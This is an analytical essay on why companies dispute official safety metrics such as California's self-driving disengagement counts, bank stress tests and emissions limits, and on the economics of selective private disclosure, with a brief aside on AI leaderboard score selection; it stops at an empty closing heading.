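# When companies reject official safety metrics: self-driving cars, bank stress tests, vehicle emissions and AI evaluations

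## What an official safety metric is and the ways a company can reject one

Governments often judge the safety of a product or a company by a number. Regulators limit how much pollution a car may emit per kilometre, estimate how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession, and have begun to require artificial intelligence (AI) developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. The companies often object that these numbers are misleading. In response, the regulator sometimes builds a better measure, but sometimes the company instead offers figures it chose itself, which nobody outside can check.

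Until its 2026 rules, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required every company with a permit to test self-driving cars to report each year how far the cars had driven themselves on public roads and how many disengagements they had had. A disengagement is a switch from autonomous to manual driving during testing. The 2019 figures from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, came to one disengagement every 13,219 miles, according to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication. The DMV published all the companies' results on 26 February 2020. Waymo said on Twitter the same day that the metric "does not provide relevant insights", according to Reuters' *Waymo joins critics of California's self-driving data reports* (2020).

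A year earlier, Waymo (2019) had written on its blog that its disengagement rate had halved and that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling varied situations, though it also argued for looking at other data. A bad result does not explain the change of tone, because Waymo's figure had since improved by another fifth. But its lead had shrunk. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, had more than doubled its own figure to 12,221 miles per disengagement. In the results that VentureBeat collected, the Chinese company Baidu was ahead of both at about 18,000 miles, based on four cars and six disengagements. This could be a motive for Waymo's complaint or evidence in its favour. Six disengagements are too few to rank companies reliably, and the California DMV (2020) itself warned that the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another".

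### Validity and checking

An official safety metric is a measurement that a regulator defines. A company must either report the result, as with the disengagement count for self-driving cars, or keep it within a limit, as with vehicle emissions. Such a limit lets the company choose how to meet it. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) that rules of this kind are only as good as the regulator's ability to monitor the outcome.

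A private metric is a safety figure that a company chooses to define, compute and publish. For the last quarter of 2019, Tesla reported one accident per 3.07 million miles driven with Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. VentureBeat noted that Tesla's official record in California for that whole year covered 12.2 miles.

Validity is the degree to which a metric tracks the safety it is meant to measure. One demanding condition in the scoring guide of *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is that a test should distinguish its target from similar traits, for instance strategic deception from a tendency to flatter the user. By the same standard, a disengagement count would have to show whether a low number reflects a capable car or an easy route. A metric is also weaker when what it measures is far removed from the harm. Yu, Engelmann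 and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 tests of AI safety and pointed out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it causes.

A figure is checkable if an outsider can recompute or test it from data the company does not control alone. For example, Yu and colleagues estimate how often a chatbot would produce harmful content by multiplying the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse by the share of real requests that are harmful. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, refused 80.6% of requests for violent or extremist content, and such requests made up 0.79% of real queries. The product is about 1.5 per thousand queries, but the paper prints 11.5. Readers can catch the error because the paper reports both inputs, which come from public datasets.

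A metric can easily have one of these properties without the other. A company's internal log of near misses may track safety very well, but nobody outside the company can see it. Anyone can request a count of the company's crashes from police files, but that count is nearly worthless for a fleet too small to have crashed. Companies that reject an official metric tend to attack its validity, while their critics worry that nobody will be able to check the replacement, and both objections can be correct at once.

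### What a company can object to

A company can accept most of a metric and dispute one part of it, most often what the regulator counts. California's definition of a disengagement covered both failures of the technology and moments when safe operation required the driver to take over. The blog post 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* separates interventions that prevented a collision or a traffic violation from those the driver made as a precaution. Apple's filing for 2018 shows how much this choice can change the rate. Its cars disengaged about once every 1.1 miles over the reporting year. From July the company also flagged a subset as "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a breach of the rules of the road. Consumer Watchdog reported a rate of one per 2,005 miles for that subset.

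A company can also object to a threshold, and it may do so without disputing the measurement itself. The disengagement count had no pass mark, but California's new rules require a maker of light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase before it moves to the next, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Tesla had questioned the need for minimum mileages while the rules were in draft, as Reuters reported in *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026).

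It also matters who runs the test and whether the method is public. In California, self-driving car companies counted their own disengagements. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs the yearly stress test of large banks itself. It kept the details of its models largely secret, according to a lawsuit by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, and its allies.

Official metrics also differ in the consequences of a bad result. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares the countries of the United Kingdom, which all had a target for ambulances to reach 75% of possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. England was the only one to include the target in a public star rating, under which the chief executives of services with no stars risked losing their jobs. It was also the only one to meet the target.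 The paper also describes an experiment on 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. Hospitals whose results the researchers published made greater efforts to improve than hospitals whose managers received the results privately. The managers of poor performers acted out of concern for their hospitals' reputations, and they correctly expected that the publicity would not reduce their market share.

A safety metric can therefore hurt a company even if it carries no fine, as long as the public can read it as a ranking. This helps explain why companies fought a disengagement count that the DMV insisted was not a ranking.

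### Forms of rejection

The mildest way to reject a metric is to report the number as required but dispute it, as Waymo did. Kyle Vogt, the founder of Cruise, did the same, calling the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV". The public still gets the figure and can consider the objection alongside it. One sign of good faith is that the company supplies the context it says is missing. California already required companies to describe the circumstances of each disengagement in writing, but Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer quoted by Claims Journal, thought they were not explaining those circumstances adequately. He said some of their objections were valid and some came across as "disingenuous".

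A company can also sue over how the regulator produces the number. The banks did this while saying that they did not oppose stress testing or capital requirements, the ABA Banking Journal reported. A successful suit might make a test more transparent, easier to pass, or both.

A company that declines to report can lose its licence if the licence depends on the report. The DMV revoked the testing permits of two companies that failed to file in 2020. A company can also decline to sign a voluntary scheme, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

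Finally, a company can arrange to fall outside the rule's scope, so that it has no number to report. In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit. Uber argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that the rules applied only to "autonomous vehicles" as the state defined them, and that its cars did not meet that definition. The same day, the DMV ordered Uber to stop. Uber suspended the programme a week later, after meeting officials from the DMV and the state attorney general's office (Fortune, 2016).

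Tesla's case is less clear-cut. In 2025 it logged no autonomous test miles in California for the sixth year in a row, Reuters found, but it also began a ride service around San Francisco in which human drivers use its "Full Self-Driving" software. Tesla has disclosed that the software is not fully autonomous, and the reporting rules exempted testing below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, roughly the point at which the system takes over watching the road from the driver. Reporting no miles may be lawful, but it leaves the public without an official figure for a service that Tesla marketed as a "robotaxi". The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules lists evidence that the department may use to decide whether a vehicle counts as autonomous, including the manufacturer's demonstrations and media sources.

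Gaming a metric is different from rejecting it. A company that games a metric improves the number without improving the safety it stands for, and it doesn't dispute the metric because it benefits from a good score. Coglianese writes that Volkswagen's diesel cars apparently detected laboratory test equipment and emitted up to 40 times as much pollution on the road as people had assumed from the legal limits. Regulators learned of this only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two cars in traffic.

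A company can game a metric without breaking the law. Fenwick (2020), an essay from a law firm, mentions self-driving companies that accused competitors of choosing easier miles over time to lower their disengagement rates. An ambulance service could hit an eight-minute target by starting the clock late. Bevan and Hamblin examined evidence of gaming in England, which is a reason for some caution about England's success. A company that praises a metric while quietly gaming it can do more damage than one that objects openly, because an open objection at least warns the regulator that something may be wrong with the metric.

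### What can happen to the metric

The regulator may replace the metric with a better one. US regulators did this with crash tests, though because of deaths rather than complaints from carmakers. Coglianese recounts that the tests for early air bags used dummies the size of an average adult man, and that manufacturers designed bags that protected such men but killed children and smaller adults in minor accidents. Regulators now require dummies of several sizes.

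The replacement may also be weaker, which is a real risk when the regulator depends on the company for its knowledge of the product. Or the regulator may keep the metric unchanged. In February 2021, a year after Waymo's tweet, the DMV still published disengagement figures. Crowe (2021) still ranked the companies by them in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, with Waymo at 29,945 miles per disengagement and Cruise at 28,520.

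A company's own figures can also replace the official metric in public debate without any decision by the regulator. Reporters and investors then cite the company's number, even though the state still collects its own. Fenwick complained in a 2020 essay that companies' voluntary safety reports read more like promotion than data.

Two of these outcomes can happen together. A regulator can improve its metric while public attention shifts to the companies' figures, so the improvement matters less than it should. A new metric may also track safety more closely than the old one but be harder for outsiders to check, so it isn't better in every respect.

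### Four questions for a substitute figure

When a company or a regulator offers another figure in place of an official metric, it helps to ask who defined the replacement, who holds the raw data, whether an outsider can recompute the figure, and what the penalty is for a false report.

A hypothetical robotaxi company announces "80% fewer serious crashes than human drivers". Its cars have had 4 serious crashes in 10 million miles, compared with 20 for human drivers over the same distance. The company chose to count a crash as "serious" only if an air bag inflated. If it had counted every crash with an injury instead, the totals might have been 18 and 30, a reduction of 40%.

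The company also holds the raw data. An outsider could get the human crashes from police records, but only the company knows which streets its cars drove their 10 million miles on, so outsiders can't adjust the comparison for the type of street. If the cars kept to quiet streets, where human drivers have 8 serious crashes over that distance instead of 20, the cars' advantage shrinks from 80% to 50%.

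A company that gives a regulator a false account can lose its right to operate, whereas a false claim in a press release may lead to some embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. California suspended Cruise's licence for driverless cars after company officials misrepresented details of a collision in October 2023. Fortune (2024) noted that a report the company later made public concluded that the officials had not meant to deceive.

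An official metric can also do badly on these questions. California defined what a disengagement was, but the companies counted them and kept the records, so outsiders had to take the totals largely on trust. A private figure can do fairly well. If the invented company released its mileage for each street and matched each crash to a police report, a sceptic could redo the comparison with human drivers on the same roads and try a different definition of "serious".

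## The case that companies are right to reject a misleading metric

A company that calls an official metric misleading may be right. The argument for rejecting the metric has four premises: the metric does not track safety, the publicity or penalties attached to it make people behave worse, the company knows its own system better than the regulator does, and the regulator can correct the metric only if someone explains what is wrong with it. If all four are true, a company that objects serves the public, even if it also has selfish reasons.

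Self-driving companies made most of this argument in early 2020, around the time California published the 2019 disengagement figures. Waymo said on Twitter that the metric did not "distinguish its performance from others in the self-driving space", Claims Journal reported. Kyle Vogt of Cruise had written in January that it was "a myth" that the count gives a "meaningful signal" of whether a self-driving car is ready for commercial use. In *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* (Urmson, 2020), Aurora co-founder Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving team, called it "misguided" to use the statistics as a measuring stick.

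### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Suppose two companies test self-driving cars, and each fleet has one real failure per 10,000 miles, meaning a moment when the car would have caused a crash if the test driver had not taken over. The first company's drivers take over only when they are sure something has gone wrong. The second company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, which adds nine precautionary takeovers over the same distance. The first company reports one disengagement per 10,000 miles and the second reports one per 1,000, so the second looks ten times worse even though its software is equally good.

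The second company may also be the safer tester, because a driver who waits for certainty has less time to act. Suppose, with invented percentages, that the waiting drivers catch 95% of real failures in time and the cautious drivers catch 99%. If each fleet has 100 failures over a million miles, the waiting drivers miss five and the cautious drivers miss one. The cautious fleet is safer whenever early takeovers succeed more often than late ones, unless the needless takeovers cause accidents.

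Real companies log takeovers of this kind. Vogt, in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, wrote that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or out of caution in situations that the car could have handled. Urmson (2020), in *Defining Progress in 2020*, described "policy disengagements", in which Aurora's drivers took over before any situation that the software had not yet learned to handle. For example, they took over before every unprotected left turn until the software could make the turn. Aurora's other main category, "reactionary disengagements", covered both drivers who thought an unsafe situation might occur and drivers who didn't like how the car was driving. So even Aurora's own labels would not separate the one real failure in the example from the nine precautions, because doing that requires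 working out what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

Route difficulty also distorts the disengagement rate. Urmson asked whether 100 million miles in a flat, dry area with no other traffic were comparable to 100 miles in Pittsburgh. Aurora's rate barely moved between its 2018 and 2019 reports, from 11.5 to 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 autonomous miles, but Urmson wrote that in a typical mile its vehicles met nearly ten times as many pedestrians as the year before. If that was true of the autonomous miles, disengagements per pedestrian encountered fell by about 90%. But people drove two-thirds of Aurora's California miles in 2019, and Urmson's comparison does not separate those miles from the autonomous ones, so humans may have been driving on most of the crowded streets. Nobody outside Aurora could tell, because the pedestrian count was a private metric.

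A noisy number can still be informative. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" but concluded that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers suggesting real capability. The 2020 rates that Crowe collected ranged from less than two miles per disengagement to nearly 30,000. Differences in caution could easily reverse the order of two companies with similar rates, but even a tenfold distortion cannot explain a gap of more than ten thousandfold.

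But some of the distortions may be much larger than tenfold. Toyota reported more than one disengagement per mile for 2019. According to Fenwick, Toyota's research institute described nearly all of them as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", a phrase it defined as any kind of disengagement. Toyota's software may have been poor, or its drivers may have been extremely careful, and the reports don't show which. A low disengagement rate is stronger evidence, because it is difficult for bad software to drive hundreds of thousands of miles in a busy city with few takeovers unless the drivers are letting failures happen, which should lead to crashes.

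The written descriptions in the reports also have uses that the rate lacks. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used California's reports to build a first classification of the causes of disengagements. Waymo had good reason to deny that the rate could be used to rank the leading companies, but it exaggerated when it claimed that the metric gave no relevant insight into what its cars could do.

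### What pressure does to a number

The next premise is that a weak metric gets worse and does harm once people have a reason to care about it. Two social scientists stated general versions of this idea in the 1970s.

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. That quantity can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when the authorities use it to control something. The line appears in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

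In a later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He wrote that it tends to hold because people change their behaviour to meet a target, and because the authorities who set the target want to claim success, so they may hold back when they notice someone manipulating the result. The best-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is stronger than Goodhart's, which claimed only a tendency.

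Self-driving cars tend to need fewer driver takeovers as their software improves. This relationship holds reasonably well as long as drivers take over whenever they like. Once reporters and investors use the takeover rate to rank companies, a company can also improve its position by choosing quieter roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. How far the metric degrades depends on how much easier those shortcuts are than fixing the software.

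Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, described a second kind of damage. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, officials judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. This made the statistic false, and it also meant that courts punished burglars less the more crimes they admitted. Campbell took this evidence seriously but conceded that most of it was anecdotal.

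Disengagement rates raise a similar concern. Urmson told Claims Journal that measuring by them creates an "odd incentive", because test drivers may feel pressure not to intervene when they should. This would be perverse for a safety rule, since the test driver is there to protect everyone else on the road. Brad Templeton (2019) made a related complaint in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*. He argued that the public interest lies in whether companies test safely, but California was measuring the quality of their prototypes, which pushed companies towards acts that might be unsafe.

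Companies may also avoid useful tests. Fenwick pointed out that a test that needs many takeovers can be perfectly safe yet make a company look further from launch than its competitors. Vogt accused companies of keeping disengagements down by planning demonstration rides to "avoid urban areas with cyclists and pedestrians". Urmson had warned in *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress* (2018) that too few disengagements can mean a car is not meeting situations it could learn from.

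All of this is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Urmson described a risk, and Claims Journal reported no case of a driver who had held back. Vogt and the companies that Fenwick mentions were accusing their rivals. Some companies clearly resisted the pressure. Cruise did all of its California testing in San Francisco, about the hardest place it could have chosen, and Aurora published a rate more than a hundred times worse than Waymo's and said this was consistent with its approach to testing. It probably helped that California attached no pass mark to the number. The premise is more convincing for metrics that decide whether a company may sell its product.

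Campbell's law is also a poor argument for abolishing a metric. Campbell wanted outside evaluators who could catch corruption, and he thought using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem. If he was right, a regulator with one corruptible metric should add others and check them.

### Why a metric loses validity as the technology improves

Waymo praised its falling disengagement rate before it rejected the metric. Its *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) charted the drop from 0.80 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.20 in 2016, and the company was still celebrating the decline in 2019. A more charitable explanation for this apparent opportunism is that the metric was better in 2017 than in 2020.

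Suppose, for example, that the software in both fleets improves at the same pace, but the cautious drivers always make nine precautionary takeovers per 10,000 miles, however good the software is.

| Real failures per 10,000 miles | Disengagements reported by the first fleet | Disengagements reported by the cautious fleet | Cautious fleet's rate compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 109 | 1.09 times |
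| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 times |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 91 times |

With early prototypes, nearly every takeover is a real failure, so the drivers' instructions hardly matter. Once failures are rare, the instructions account for most of the difference between the fleets. The cautious company can then make its software ten times more reliable, cutting failures from 1 to 0.1 per 10,000 miles, and see its reported rate fall by only 9%. Drivers would probably take over less often as they came to trust the car, which would lower the rate further. But the metric would then partly measure the drivers' trust, which could be misplaced.

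Companies also change what they test as the technology matures. Waymo argued in 2019 that disengagements will occur whenever it adds skills or enters new territory, and that they are "actually a good thing" because each exposes a problem that engineers can fix. Fenwick quotes Jack Stewart, a transport reporter, who gave the example of a company that tests buggy new software in California, near its headquarters, while running a smooth commercial service in Arizona, where it doesn't have to report disengagements. California's figure would then exclude the service that passengers use.

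Eventually the companies remove the safety driver, and the event the regulator was counting can no longer happen. *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, a blog post on a later year's reports, notes that Cruise reported no disengagements in 6,400 miles without a safety driver. In such a car, a disengagement can only be a stop order from a remote operations centre or a software failure notice, and the car would typically come to a quick stop. That is a different event from a human grabbing the wheel, so it makes little sense to add these miles to those driven with a safety driver. The distance was also too short to prove much, since a fleet averaging one failure per 10,000 miles would have a slightly better than even chance of driving 6,400 miles without one.

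A regulator who picks a metric early in a technology's development tends to pick an event that is common and easy to log then. As the technology improves, the event becomes rarer and its meaning changes. Regulators therefore have reason to expect well-founded complaints from companies over time, and to schedule a later review of the metric when they adopt it.

### The company's knowledge and its interest

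A self-driving company has the sensor recordings from each takeover and can replay the scene in simulation to estimate what the car would have done without the takeover. Aurora turned its reactionary disengagements into virtual tests that new software had to pass. The regulator gets a count and a short description. Vogt suggested that companies and regulators would learn more about why disengagements happened by reviewing large amounts of raw video than they did from the count.

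In bank stress tests, a bank knows its own loans, but the Federal Reserve knows the models that turn those loans into a predicted loss. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA joins stress test lawsuit against the Fed* (2024), the trade groups that sued the Fed called stress testing and capital requirements "instrumental to the safety and soundness of the U.S. financial system" but objected to the "opaque aspects" of the method. Rob Nichols, the head of the American Bankers Association, wanted the Fed to publish its models and scenarios and invite comment. Banks can't easily find errors in models they haven't seen, so this request supports their claim to want a better test. But the association had also complained that the tests led to higher capital requirements, and Nichols said that publication would help banks "prepare". Under Goodhart's law, banks that prepare for a known test can improve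 their results without becoming safer.

A company that knows more also has more to gain from rejecting a metric. In *Reforms as experiments*, Campbell (1969) observed that most administrators prefer to limit evaluations to those whose outcomes they can control, and that ambiguity and a lack of comparable figures give them more control over what the public hears. He was writing about government officials, but the incentive is at least as strong for companies whose investors are waiting for a launch.

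Cruise's behaviour fits this description. Vogt promised a statistically sound comparison of Cruise's cars with human drivers, but only once the cars were ready for deployment. The public and the regulator needed that evidence earlier, to judge whether the cars were ready. Crowe reported that in February 2021, a year after Vogt called the disengagement signal a myth, Cruise advertised its latest rate and added that it had had no "reportable disengagements" in the last three months of 2020. Waymo, whose rate was slightly better, repeated that the measure "simply can't be predictive of real world performance". Inside knowledge also doesn't guarantee good judgement about safety. Vogt resigned as Cruise's chief executive in November 2023 after a recall of all 950 of its vehicles, according to Michigan Public's *Vogt resigns as CEO of Cruise following safety concerns over self-driving vehicles*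 (2023).

None of this makes Vogt's objection wrong. Anyone can check the arithmetic showing that precautionary takeovers inflate the rate. But readers of Urmson's estimate that one virtual mile could be as insightful as 1,000 miles on the open road had to trust a company that had invested heavily in virtual testing. A regulator can accept an argument like Vogt's on its merits, even from an interested party, and ask for data before accepting a claim like Urmson's.

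### Telling the regulator what to measure instead

The last premise is that a metric improves only if someone complains. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* gives this some support, because it cites stakeholder comments in explaining the switch to system failure reports, which the 2026 rules brought in. But outsiders can complain too. Templeton did so on his blog, and the researchers who measured Volkswagen's emissions on the road found a far more serious flaw than any carmaker had volunteered. Outsiders usually don't know what the company could record instead, so a company's objection is most valuable when it includes a proposed alternative.

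The objections of 2020 differed in what they offered instead. Waymo named no replacement in its Twitter complaint, as the press quoted it. Urmson suggested that the DMV join other agencies in talking regularly with the companies, which might have educated officials but would have given the public no number. Vogt's video reviews had a similar drawback, unless someone published the findings.

This matters because the public had little other information. Claims Journal described the disengagement data as "the only standardized measure" of the technology available to the public in the United States. Arizona and Florida had become hubs for testing partly because they did not require disclosure. Fenwick, though a critic of the metric, called the situation an "information desert". If California had accepted the companies' objections and stopped collecting the reports, people in San Francisco would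 have known as little about the cars on their streets as people in Phoenix did.

Pete Kelly, an analyst at the research firm LMC Automotive, made the most practical suggestion in the Claims Journal article. He thought policymakers should spell out when a test driver should take control, and companies should describe more fully what the vehicle was doing at the time. Common instructions would remove much of the difference between the two fleets in the example, and fuller descriptions would help an auditor tell the one real failure from the nine precautions. Both changes would have kept a public number while addressing the companies' main complaint about it.

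## The case that rejection replaces a public number with a private one

Kelly wanted to repair the public number, but critics of the companies fear that the companies' own figures will replace it.

Companies seldom criticize a metric that makes them look good, as Cruise's later advertising of its disengagement rate suggests. When they reject a metric, they also choose its replacement. Waymo, Tesla and Cruise have all published their own safety figures, and if each company defines a serious crash differently, nobody can tell which has the safest cars.

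People who hold this view can accept that the official number is flawed, but they say it should stay in force until a better one is in use and outsiders can check it. San Francisco asked California to keep disengagement rates, and Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, objected to stress-test changes that banks had sought.

A company that dislikes a metric has a reason to help finish its replacement quickly if the old metric stays in force until the new one works. If the old metric lapses first, the company has little reason to help, and may do better by arguing over the details for years.

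### Why silence should count as bad news

One line of economic theory suggests that none of this should matter, because companies with good results will publish them anyway and the public will infer that the rest have bad results. Grossman (1981) illustrated this in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* with a seller of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples and can count them for free after the sale, so the seller cannot lie. If the label promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty.

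The same reasoning works with several companies. Suppose five robotaxi companies have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 serious crashes per million miles, and the public knows these rates but not which company has which. While all five are silent, the public assumes each has the average rate of 3. The companies with 1 and 2 can show they are safer than that by publishing. The remaining three then average 4, so the company with 3 publishes as well. The last two average 4.5, so the company with 4 publishes, and everyone knows that the last company has 5. Economists call this unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) similarly concluded that buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

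*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, lists eight assumptions behind unravelling, many of them strong. For example, quality must have a single dimension, disclosure must cost nothing, and buyers must draw the right conclusion when a company discloses nothing. Safety figures often break these assumptions. If they didn't, a law against lying would be enough, and California could have scrapped its disengagement reports without harming the public. Two of these failures matter most here.

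### Claims that outsiders cannot verify

If nobody can check the five companies' crash rates, the company with 5 crashes can claim to have 1 as easily as the company that really does. Readers know this, so they ignore every claim and keep assuming an average of 3. The safest company gains nothing by publishing, so unravelling never starts.

Grossman limited his result to statements that an outsider can easily verify, such as the weight of a diamond. His counterexample was a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can test because "best" is too vague. Private safety metrics are often only partly verifiable. A company may count crashes accurately but use its own definition of "serious."

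### Not knowing what the company has measured

Unravelling also fails if a silent company might have nothing to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or none.

Suppose there are 100 companies with safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 75 have measured their score while 25 have not. Outsiders know these proportions, but a company cannot prove that it has measured nothing. The 25 that have not measured stay silent, and their true scores average 50. If the companies that know they score below 33 also stay silent, that adds another 25, whose scores average about 17. The whole silent group then averages about 33, so outsiders treat every silent company as if it scored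 33. A company that scores 40 gains by publishing and one that scores 20 gains by staying silent, so neither has a reason to change, and a third of the companies that know their score keep it secret. Even if 96 of the 100 companies had measured their safety, the worst 16 of them could still benefit from silence, because outsiders could not distinguish them from the four that had not.

An official metric solves this problem because it requires companies to measure as well as publish. Everyone knew that a company testing self-driving cars in California had a disengagement count, so a missing report was suspicious. A law that only requires companies to publish whatever they find can discourage them from measuring. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

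People may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player had private information and could show it to another player or withhold it. Informed players tended to disclose favourable information and withhold unfavourable information, and many recipients were not sceptical enough when information was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of safety claims rarely get such feedback, since serious accidents are uncommon.

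### Picking the best of five honest measures

A company can overstate its safety without publishing a false figure. Suppose it uses five measures to estimate how much safer its cars are than human drivers: air-bag crashes, injuries, insurance claims, police reports and near misses. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The company publishes only the highest estimate.

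The published figure will be too high unless all five estimates fall below the truth, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening. To find the average overstatement, let φ(x) be the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) the chance that a single error falls below x. For the largest error to be x, one of the five must equal x and the other four must fall below it, so the density of the largest error is 5φ(x)Φ(x)⁴. The largest error averages 1.16 standard deviations, or about 12 percentage points in this example, so a company whose cars are exactly as safe as human drivers would on average announce that they are 12% safer.

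| Measures to choose from | Average overstatement in standard deviations | Average claim by a company no safer than human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% safer |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6% safer |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12% safer |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15% safer |
| 20 | 1.87 | 19% safer |

Readers could correct for this if they knew how many measures the company had tried, but they usually don't.

Assuming independent errors exaggerates the overstatement, because measures taken from the same miles on the same roads will share some of their errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement falls from 1.16 to 0.82 standard deviations. More data also reduces it, since four times the mileage would halve the standard deviation. However, real measures also capture different things, and more mileage doesn't remove the bias from choosing among them. For example, a car that brakes abruptly may seldom hit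 anyone but often get hit from behind, and its maker can choose to publish only the crashes in which its car struck something.

AI developers have made this sort of choice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard had let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised a developer's score by about 100 points. Part of such a gain can be real, because the highest-scoring version may also be the best. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their proposed ban on retracting scores after submitting a model would apply to Cohere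 too. The leaderboard measures popularity, not safety, but a developer could select among safety scores in the same way.

### What companies and schools chose to publish

The closest real test of a private metric against an official one comes from American electricity companies. In 1994 the US Department of Energy set up a voluntary registry for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Participants could report on the whole company or on a single project, compare their emissions with a past year or a hypothetical baseline, and count either total emissions or emissions per unit of output. The same companies had to file their fuel use with the federal energy regulator. A company officer and an independent accountant had to certify those filings, and false ones carried significant penalties. Power plants had no practical way to capture carbon at the time, so a researcher could estimate a company's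 real emissions from the fuel it burned.

Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, found that participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose, and that the emissions of companies that stayed out of the registry fell. A participant could do this without lying. For example, it could replace coal with gas at one plant and report a saving of a million tons, while its other plants emitted two million tons more.

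*Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014), a later paper, found a more mixed pattern among 54 participating companies from 1995 to 2003 (396 yearly observations). Many companies exaggerated their reductions, but many others understated them. Kim and Lyon's explanation is that growing companies need permits and want to look green to regulators, whereas companies under pressure from investors would rather not advertise costly environmental spending. Scrutiny from regulators and environmental groups weakened the effects of growth and low profits. Understatement is probably rarer for safety figures, since few investors would object to a robotaxi company reporting a low crash rate. The main lesson still applies to safety figures, though. Researchers could test the voluntary claims only because the companies had to file certified data elsewhere, so a regulator that ends an official series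 may also remove the best way to check the private figures that replace it.

Business schools are an example of selective disclosure in which every figure is true and public. *Strategic Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2014) recorded which of 38 rankings 240 American MBA programmes displayed on their websites in 2012. About 65% mentioned at least one ranking, and 72% of those obscured some detail, for instance by writing "top 20" for a school in 20th place or by quoting an old ranking without the current one. Weaker schools also used flattering substitutes, such as the Princeton Review's unordered list of good business schools. Among schools that the magazine U.S. News left unranked, 30% mentioned being on that list, compared with none of the magazine's top 50.

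The very best schools were the least likely to mention a ranking, presumably because applicants already knew how good they were. Ethier (2026), in *In The Rankings Game, B-Schools Can ‘Lose by Gaining’*, reported on a newer Oxford analysis of 144 programmes, which found that skipping a ranking can benefit a school. So a regulator cannot safely assume that a company which withholds a figure did badly, as the unravelling result would require. Companies may well have more freedom to select safety figures than schools have to select rankings, because a school cannot write its own rankings and a sceptical applicant can look up the ones it left out.

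Voluntary disclosure has also been patchy for products with direct effects on health. Dranove and Jin describe research on salad dressings, whose makers could have printed the fat content cheaply and credibly. Many makers of fattier dressings did not until a law forced them to, and the fattiest dressings then lost significant sales. Only about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, voluntarily disclosed their quality scores, and some took part in the scoring but told the scorers not to publish the result. Insurers that published their scores did better on average, but some that did not publish were better than some that did.

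### What the public loses when a series ends

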